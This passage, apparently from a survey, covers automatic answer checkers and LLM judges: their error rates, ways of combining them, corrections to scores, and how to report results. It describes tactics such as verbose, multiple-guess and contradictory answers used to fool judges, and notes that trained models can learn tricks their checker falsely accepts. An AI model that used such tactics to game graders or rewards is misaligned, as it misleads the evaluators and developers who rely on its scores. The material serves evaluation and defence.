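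GPT-4o supplied the labels for all of these comparisons, so the other judges were measured against the labels of one judge. Two human annotators checked 1,000 of those labels, and agreement was high (a kappa of 0.93). Still, a difference of one or two percentage points between checkers could come from errors in the labels.

Rule-based checkers reject far more correct answers outside mathematics. The three in the study rejected 5% to 22% of correct answers on the mathematics sets but 42% to 65% on WebInstruct-Verified, where answers take more varied forms. Of the answers they accepted, 98% to 100% were still correct. They also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve harder problems whose answers are more complicated to write.

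*Eliminating Discriminative Shortcuts in Multiple Choice Evaluations with Answer Matching* (2025) compared human grading with three other ways of scoring models: multiple choice, a judge without reference answers, and a judge that checks a free-text response against a reference answer. Multiple choice agreed poorly with the human graders, and models could often score well on popular tests without seeing the questions. The judge with a reference answer agreed with the graders about as closely as the graders agreed with each other, even when the judge was a small recent model. Small judges did worse in mathematics, but the two studies used different models and questions.

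### Why some checkers mostly reject and others mostly accept

Strict rules for final answers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while containment and keyword rules accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi find that judges tend to accept too much, yet most of the judges in the table above rejected many correct answers. These results are compatible because whether a checker errs by accepting or rejecting depends on what it requires of an answer. For example, exact match tests the whole response, while containment ignores everything around the matching string.

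A judge's errors depend a lot on whether it has a reference answer and how short that answer is. On Skywork-OR1, the judges had short reference answers, and most of their errors were rejections of correct answers. For every 100 correct answers, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 88 and rejected 12. Since 2.1% of the answers it accepted were wrong, it also accepted about 2 wrong answers (88 × 0.021/0.979). The verifier on MATH-500 had no reference answer, and it accepted twice as many wrong answers as it rejected correct ones.

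Longer answers and partial credit also seem to make judges more likely to accept an answer. In the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the judge often gave credit to answers that covered only part of a criterion. One exception to the pattern is AceMath-7B-RM, a language model that rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that what a checker tests and who built it matter more than whether it is a rule or a model.

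### Verbose, multiple and contradictory answers

Khatore and colleagues tested whether tactics such as listing several guesses, which gets wrong answers past containment checks, also work on judges. They had GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B answer 3,565 questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with the multiple-choice options removed. Each model answered every question in four styles: ordinary (three or four sentences), verbose (10 to 15 sentences), naming several possibilities, and contradictory.

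Four language models then compared each response with the reference answer, once giving binary verdicts (0 or 1) and once giving graded verdicts (0 to 1 in steps of 0.1).

Overall, none of the three tactics raised scores. Verbose, multiple and contradictory answers mostly scored lower than ordinary ones. The main exception was with the smallest judge, Gemma-2-2B, on GPQA Diamond.

The researchers also calculated an attack success rate, the share of questions on which the manipulated answer scored higher than the ordinary one. For the multiple-answer style on GPQA Diamond, the rate ranged from 0% to 9.4% with binary verdicts and from 13.0% to 48.9% with graded ones. The researchers take this as evidence that binary verdicts are harder to manipulate, but the two ranges measure different things. An attack on a binary verdict succeeds only if the judge rejects the ordinary answer and accepts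 the manipulated one, whereas an attack on a graded verdict succeeds with any increase in score, such as from 0.3 to 0.4.

The average change in score is a better guide because it also includes the answers that lost marks. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the answers, naming several possibilities lowered the average graded score for all four judges, on both conceptual and quantitative questions. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote them, naming several possibilities raised the average in seven of the eight combinations of judge and question type. The increases were small, at most 0.22 standard deviations. One possible reason is that the weaker model is wrong more often and so gains more from partial credit when the right answer is among those it lists. With binary verdicts, the average rose in five of 16 combinations, three of which involved Gemma-2-2B. The data therefore favour binary verdicts, though by less than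 the success rates suggest.

Gemma-2-2B also shows how a success rate can mislead. It accepted far more answers than the other judges, including every answer on some groups of questions. When a judge already accepts the ordinary answer, manipulation can't raise the score, so the judge appears resistant. On GPT-4.1 mini's quantitative answers, the binary success rate for manipulating Gemma-2-2B was 0%.

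Nobody graded the responses by hand, so the study doesn't give false accept rates. A manipulated answer may have scored lower because the judge detected the manipulation or because the answer was worse. The prompt for multiple answers, for instance, told the model to be vague and said that accuracy was unnecessary. The result is still encouraging for someone choosing a checker, because simple tactics that reliably defeat containment gained little or nothing against most of these judges, at least when the judges had a reference answer.

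### Shuffled and off-topic answers

Judges in the ELOQUENT competition had a harder task because they received a source text, a question and an answer, but no reference answer. The organizers compared the judges' ratings of ordinary answers with those of spoiled answers. In one test, they shuffled the words of the answer or swapped the source text for an unrelated one. In another, they replaced the answer with the answer to a different question. The text and captions of *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* disagree about which of two sets of ratings belongs to this second test, so the last column gives both.

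| Judge | Ordinary answers | Shuffled words or wrong source text | Off-topic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 83 | 33 | 59 or 67 |
| Mistral-7B | 62 | 55 | 58 or 59 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 66 | 13 | 26 or 49 |

Nearly all the spoiled answers deserved a rating close to 0, but Mistral-7B's ratings hardly reflected the changes. Its ratings of the shuffled group averaged 55.4, with a standard deviation of 49.6. With that average on a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation can't be much larger than √(55.4 × 44.6), or 49.7, and it comes this close only if almost every rating is 0 or 100. Mistral-7B must therefore have given full marks to about 55% of these answers.

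All three judges rated off-topic answers higher than shuffled ones. A fluent answer to the wrong question is harder to catch than shuffled words because the error shows only when someone compares the answer with the question. In contrast, the simpler scorer in the study by Ding and colleagues had the most trouble with shuffled answers.

Without a reference answer, the judges could score a wrong answer as highly as the correct one. One question asked which of three statements matched a fact-checking article and whether it was true. Gemma-3-27B gave a score of 100 to both the correct answer, "TRUE, SECTION C", and the wrong answer "FALSE, SECTION C". Exact match against the reference answer would have accepted the first and rejected the second with very little computation.

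### Grading students against a rubric

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* used Qwen 2.5 72B to grade answers from SciEntsBank, a collection of school science answers. The model was given the question, the reference answer and the dataset's grading guidelines. With two labels, correct and incorrect, it agreed with the human labels on 76% of the answers (a kappa of 0.51). With five labels, which separate partly correct, contradictory and irrelevant answers, agreement dropped to 57% (a kappa of 0.34).

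With five labels, the judge was more lenient than the human graders. It often marked partly correct answers as correct and irrelevant answers as partly correct. Keyword checkers also tend to accept irrelevant answers that are on the right topic, so a judge that gives them partial credit does not fully remove that weakness. However, the judge rejected more than 90% of the fixed strings, such as "Solution", that the researchers substituted for student answers.

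Small changes to genuine answers also affected the verdicts. Replacing words with synonyms reduced agreement more than typing errors or paraphrasing did. Some of this reduction may be due to flaws in the test. In two cases that the researchers examined, the automatic replacement had changed the meaning or broken the grammar, so the judge had some reason to reject the answer.

### Cost, repeatability and changes of version

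Unlike a string comparison, a judge has to run a language model for every answer. In one of Huang and colleagues' training runs, adding a judge with 1.5 billion parameters increased the training time by 25.7%, even though it checked only responses that a rule had already rejected. Their runs took about three days on 32 high-end processors, so the extra time was a real expense. A school with 1,000 answers to mark would spend very little on running one small judge, but checking the doubtful verdicts would take noticeable work.

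Judges are also less repeatable than rules. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* ran the judge ten times on each answer, at ten times the cost of a single run, and kept the verdict only if enough runs agreed. At the strictest setting, which required all ten runs to agree, the judge returned a verdict on 85.6% of answers with two labels and 54% with five. With two labels, the judge therefore marked roughly one answer in seven correct in some runs and incorrect in others. Its unanimous two-label verdicts matched the human label only 81.1% of the time.

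Developers can make a judge more repeatable by having it always choose the most probable next token. Khatore and colleagues did this, and also stored each verdict and reused it when the same request came up again. Reusing a verdict guarantees the same result, but it doesn't show whether the model would give that verdict again, or whether a trivial rewording of the response would change it.

Replacing the judge can change many verdicts. In the ELOQUENT competition, Gemma-3-27B and GPT-4.1-nano placed 82% of ordinary student answers in the same third of the rating scale, and Mistral-7B agreed with each of them on 68%. On answers with shuffled words, agreement between pairs of judges fell to 47–57%. If a benchmark switches judges between two rounds, its scores can therefore change even when the tested models have not.

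A new version of the same judge can also cause this, and it may improve in one respect while getting worse in another. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as a verifier cut its false reject rate on Skywork-OR1 from 27.9% to 13.3%. But the trained version accepted more of the deliberately wrong answers in five of the six categories that Huang and colleagues report in detail. Anyone who uses a judge from an outside provider should record the exact version, as the ELOQUENT organizers did with the dated release of GPT-4.1-nano, and test any new version on known wrong answers before switching to it. Lexical checkers need the same precaution when their code or settings change, but their owner can keep running the old program. If a provider withdraws an old model, nobody can reproduce the scores that depended on it.

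## Combining checks, measuring their errors and reporting scores

Many grading programs use both a word-matching rule and a model that compares meanings. The errors that remain depend on which answers the program sends to the model.

### Ways to connect a rule and a model

Suppose the rule accepts a share a₁ of wrong answers and rejects a share r₁ of correct ones, and the model's rates are a₂ and r₂. Assume for now that the rule's errors are independent of the model's.

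The most common design accepts every answer the rule accepts and sends the rest to the model. A wrong answer passes if the rule accepts it, or if the rule rejects it and the model accepts it, so the false accept rate is a₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂. A correct answer fails only if both reject it, so the false reject rate is r₁r₂.

The opposite design sends only the rule's acceptances to the model. A wrong answer is then accepted only if both checkers accept it, which happens at a rate of a₁a₂. A correct answer is rejected if either checker rejects it, which happens at a rate of r₁ + (1 − r₁)r₂. Running both checkers on every answer and requiring both to accept produces the same verdicts, because a rejection by the rule is final either way. This requires more model calls, but it reveals every disagreement between the two checkers.

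The table's error rates for word matching are close to those that Wang and colleagues found. The judge is hypothetical, and it accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones.

| Design | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 4% | 20% |
| Judge alone | 5% | 10% |
| Judge rechecks the rule's rejections | 4% + 96% × 5% = 8.8% | 20% × 10% = 2% |
| Judge rechecks the rule's acceptances, or both must accept | 4% × 5% = 0.2% | 20% + 80% × 10% = 28% |

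Having a judge recheck only the answers a lexical rule rejects corrects most false rejects, but it leaves all of the rule's false accepts in place and adds some made by the judge. For example, if a containment rule accepts "Ice is less dense than water. That is false.", the judge never receives the answer, even if it would easily have detected the retraction. *VisualNeedle* used this design, and nearly all the errors in its human audit were false accepts.

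### Shared errors

Multiplying the rates is valid only if the judge is equally likely to accept a wrong answer whether the rule accepted or rejected it, which often isn't the case. If the correct answer is 12 and the extraction step passes both checkers only the 12 from "The answer is 15, certainly not 12", both will accept it. An error in the reference answer also causes both to err.

Let a₁ and a₂ be the false accept rates of two checkers, and b the share of wrong answers that both accept. The combined false accept rate is b if both must accept, and a₁ + a₂ − b if one is enough. If the checkers' errors are independent, b equals a₁a₂, but it can be as large as the smaller of a₁ and a₂. The same limits apply to the share of correct answers that both reject. Suppose the judge accepts half of the wrong answers that the rule accepts and rejects 40% of the correct answers that the rule rejects,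 while its overall false accept and false reject rates stay at 5% and 10%.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Either may accept: false accepts | 8.8% | 7% |
| Either may accept: false rejects | 2% | 8% |
| Both must accept: false accepts | 0.2% | 2% |
| Both must accept: false rejects | 28% | 22% |

Errors that both checks share most increase the error rate that each design is meant to reduce. When both checks must accept an answer, the false accept rate is ten times the rate predicted by multiplying their separate rates.

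Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. Combining checkers that fail for different reasons works better, and one way to do this is to give the judge the full response instead of the extracted answer.

### Two systems that recheck rejections

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) first measured how many correct answers a rule for checking mathematics rejected. A model wrote four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, and the rule rejected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models reread these responses, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake. They did not report a similar hand check of the other 139,000, so the true share could be higher.

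The 38.5% is a share of rejected responses, so it is not the false reject rate. The model wrote about a million responses. If the rule accepted nearly all the others and they were correct, it rejected 87,000 of roughly 860,000 correct answers, a false reject rate of about 10%.

Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, to find correct answers that a rule rejects. It runs only when the rule rejects a response, and adds about 6% overhead to training. It gives a verdict without written reasoning because a version that reasoned first was too slow. Huang and colleagues also used a model to check only the responses that a rule had rejected.

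Using TinyV's verdicts as the reward raised the average score of two Qwen models on four mathematics tests by 2.6 and 2.8 points. Most of the gain came from a test whose answers are hard to check, where the models improved by 10.0 and 6.4 points. On the other three tests, each model improved on two and got worse on one. The models were also trained on questions where the rule had rejected correct answers, so the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary set. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has reported TinyV's false accept rate, which matters because training can reinforce the wrong answers it accepts.

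*Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design in a benchmark of 145 tasks, in which a model answers questions by calling a series of Korean government data services. For a text answer, the program removes spaces and special characters, compares the result with every acceptable answer, and sends it to a judge if nothing matches. For a numerical answer, it removes commas, evaluates any expression, allows a small difference, and sends the answer to the judge if it still doesn't match. Open-ended answers, such as those to legal questions, go straight to the judge.

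The judge's instructions for text answers require it to reject contradictory responses, but it receives a text answer only after matching has failed, so a response with a matching final answer passes even if the rest contradicts it. Normalization could also cause false accepts that never reach the judge. If the program strips the decimal point as a special character, "3.5%" and "35%" both become "35". With only 145 tasks, sending the matched answers to the judge as well would add few calls and would reveal such cases.

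### How errors distort a score

A benchmark score is the share of answers that the checker accepts, so it follows the same formula as the average reward in training. If c is the share of correct answers, and a and r are the false accept and false reject rates, the observed score s is

s = a + c(1 − a − r)

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%. If the checker accepts 80% of wrong answers instead, the score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 86%.

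The measured score of 58% is close to the true score of 60% only because the errors nearly cancel. Rejecting correct answers lowers the score by 6 points, and accepting wrong ones raises it by 4. If the false accept rate were 15%, the errors would cancel exactly and the score would be 60%, even though 12% of the verdicts would be wrong. An accurate total therefore doesn't show that the individual marks are right.

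Checker errors also shrink the measured gap between two models to 1 − a − r times its true size, where a is the share of wrong answers accepted and r is the share of correct answers rejected. If both rates are 10%, a true gap of 20 points appears as 16. If a rises to 80% and r stays at 10%, the same gap appears as 2.

### Correcting the score

If someone has measured both error rates, they can work backwards from the observed score by solving the formula for c:

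c = (s − a) / (1 − a − r)

For the two scores above, this gives (0.58 − 0.10)/0.80 = 60% and (0.86 − 0.80)/0.10 = 60%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval.

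When the denominator is small, a small change in the observed score changes the corrected score a lot. In the second case, the denominator is 0.10, so an observed score of 87% instead of 86% would have raised the corrected score from 60% to 70%.

It also assumes that the error rates are the same for the new answers as for the answers used to measure them. The new set may contain more or fewer correct answers, but its wrong answers must be about as likely to pass. Suppose an examiner measures a false accept rate of 10% on ordinary answers, and the checker then meets adversarial answers, of which it accepts 80%. The observed score is 86%, and the correction gives

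(0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 95%

The true share is still 60%, so the correction has moved the score further from the truth. The examiner can't detect this from the score, because a class with 95% correct answers would produce the same 86%.

Ordinary differences between models can cause the same failure. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared pair of error rates put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at separating right from wrong for Gemma's answers (1 − a − r was 0.09) than for Qwen's (0.38), so no single pair of rates fitted both models.

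Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Another method, PPI++, starts from a sample of the model's answers that people have marked:

estimated share correct = h + λ(s − sₕ)

Here h is the share of the sample that people marked correct, sₕ is the judge's score on that sample, and s is its score on the remaining answers. The weight λ shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate then relies mostly on the human marks. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its 14.9-point gap was too large. When a judge is this unreliable, effort is better spent on human marking than on improving the formula.

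### A published confusion matrix

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark on South Korean fire-safety law. Part of it consists of questions the public sent to the National Fire Agency, with the agency's official replies as reference answers. GPT-4o judged whether each model's answer was correct and sufficiently complete. To test the judge, two of the researchers marked GPT-4o's own answers and agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88). The table shows percentages of all the answers they marked.

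| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct according to people | 61.2 | 10.8 | 72.0 |
| Wrong according to people | 0.9 | 27.1 | 28.0 |
| Total | 62.1 | 37.9 | 100 |

People marked 72.0% of the model's answers correct and 28.0% wrong. The judge accepted 3.2% of the wrong answers (its false accept rate), or 0.9% of all answers, and rejected 15% of the correct ones (its false reject rate), or 10.8% of all answers. It agreed with people on 88.3% of answers but gave the model a score of only 62.1%. Correcting that score for the two error rates recovers the human figure, since (0.621 − 0.032)/(1 − 0.032 − 0.15) = 0.72. This does not test the formula, because the rates come from the same answers.

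The rates are for GPT-4o judging its own answers, and Fiedler's results are a reason not to apply them to the other models in the benchmark. Many of the false rejects came from cases where the official reply was short and the model gave more detail, so a model with a different style could have a different rate. The false accepts tended to be general answers that left out a necessary detail, such as the name of a ministry.

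Chae and colleagues also scored the answers by word overlap, using ROUGE-L. When the models received the relevant legal text, Qwen3-8B scored 39.0 and GPT-4o scored 26.5, but the judge accepted 18% of Qwen's answers and 59% of GPT-4o's. The judge may be biased towards its own answers, but the gap is large enough to make word overlap a doubtful guide to which model gave better legal advice.

### How many answers to test

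A test with no false accepts does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is a, the chance that n independent wrong answers all fail is (1 − a)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level:

a = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Wrong answers tested, none accepted | The true rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
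| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 answers, dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same result. Ray's SymPy checker accepted none of 60 wrong answers, so it could still accept as many as about 5% of wrong answers. It could parse only 36 of the 60, so the limit for wrong answers it can parse is about 8%.

Only wrong answers can be used to estimate the false accept rate, and a test set of mostly correct answers contains few of them. If Chae and colleagues had marked one answer to each of their benchmark's 876 real questions, about 245 would have been wrong and 8 of those falsely accepted. Even then, its 95% interval would run from about 1.7% to 6.3%.

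The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, but answers to the same question often fail together. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule's failures on eight responses to the same question. With m responses per question and a correlation of ρ, n responses give about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 800 responses to 100 questions, this is 800/4.71, or about 170. More questions are therefore better than more responses to each question. Answers from the same template cause a similar problem. Since all of math-verify's false accepts in Ray's test came from one template family, its overall rate depends on how many examples of that family Ray included. A rate for each family is more useful.

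Even a test of 3,000 ordinary wrong answers sets no limit on the false accept rate for adversarial ones.

### Choosing a checker

Which checkers are suitable depends partly on the type of answer. The recommendations below follow from the tests in this and earlier sections, but nobody has compared all of them in a single study.

| Expected answer | Checker to start with | Wrong answer to test first |
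|---|---|---|
| Name, year or option letter | Exact match with listed variants | Two candidates in one answer |
| Whole number | Exact comparison of a marked final answer | The correct number plus one |
| Measurement | Numerical comparison with a stated tolerance and unit | The right number in the wrong unit |
| Mathematical expression | Symbolic checker, with a verifier for its rejections | The right expression in the working, but a different final answer |
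| Set of items | Set comparison that penalizes extra items | Every plausible item |
| Explanation | Semantic judge with a reference answer and written criteria | The reversed claim |
| Changed record | Comparison of the final record, plus required steps | An agent that does nothing |

The choice of checker also depends on what happens when it is wrong. A simple rule is good enough for a practice quiz, where a false reject is an annoyance that the student can dispute. Anyone ranking models should measure the checker's error rates separately for each model and, if the scores are close, have people mark a sample of each model's answers.

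When a checker provides a training reward, the most important errors are false accepts that the model can learn to produce. Gupta and Joshi note that some studies advise developers to favour precision, while others advise them to maximize 1 − a − r. For example, 1 − a − r is 0.59 for a strict checker with a = 1% and r = 40%, and 0.80 for a lenient one with a = 15% and r = 5%. The lenient checker gives the stronger signal if its errors are random. If its false accepts all come from one trick, the model may learn the trick, and the strict checker is safer. A developer usually can't tell in advance which case applies, so it is sensible to start with a strict checker and accept more formats one at a time, rerunning the adversarial tests after each change.

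### When to refer answers to a person

For an exam, a person should decide the doubtful cases. Suppose 1,000 students answer a question, 600 of them correctly, and a rule accepts 4% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. The rule rejects 504 answers, and a teacher who reads all of them restores marks to the 120 students who were right. But 16 wrong answers still get marks, because the teacher never reads the 496 accepted answers. A random sample of 100 accepted answers would contain about three wrong ones, enough to show the teacher what kind of wrong answer the rule accepts.

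A teacher who also runs a judge can read less by checking only the answers on which the rule and the judge disagree. If the judge has the 5% and 10% error rates used earlier and its errors are independent of the rule's, the teacher reads about 190 of the 1,000 answers, while 0.2% of wrong answers still pass and 2% of correct ones fail. With the shared errors from the earlier table, the teacher reads only about 104 answers, but 2% of wrong answers pass and 8% of correct ones fail. Because fewer disagreements can mean more shared mistakes, the teacher should also read a sample of the answers on which the checkers agree.

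A program should also refer an answer to a person if it can't parse the answer, if the answer contains several candidates, or if repeated runs of the judge give different verdicts. Before a rejection denies someone a qualification, a person should read the answer, whatever the checkers' results.

### What to publish

A score is hard to interpret if readers don't know how the checker graded the answers. The list below draws on reporting advice from Gupta and Joshi, Fiedler and Ray.

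| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Checker | Name, exact version and settings, plus the full prompt for a judge |
| Extraction | Where the program looks for the answer, its fallback rules, and what it does with several candidates |
| Formats covered | The notations the checker supports, and the share of responses on which it returned no verdict |
| Errors on ordinary answers | False accepts and false rejects for each model or group of students, with the number of wrong and correct answers tested |
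| Errors on adversarial answers | The same counts for each family of wrong answers and its matched controls |
| Human marks | How many answers people marked, how they chose them, and how often the markers agreed |
| Score | The raw score, any correction, and an interval that says which sources of uncertainty it includes |
| Training, if any | Error rates on the model's own responses at the start and end, and an independent score beside the reward |

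Counts are more useful than percentages alone, because "0 of 60" shows the sample size behind a 0% result. If privacy allows, the publisher should also release the responses and verdicts, so that anyone who disagrees with the acceptance rule can regrade them.
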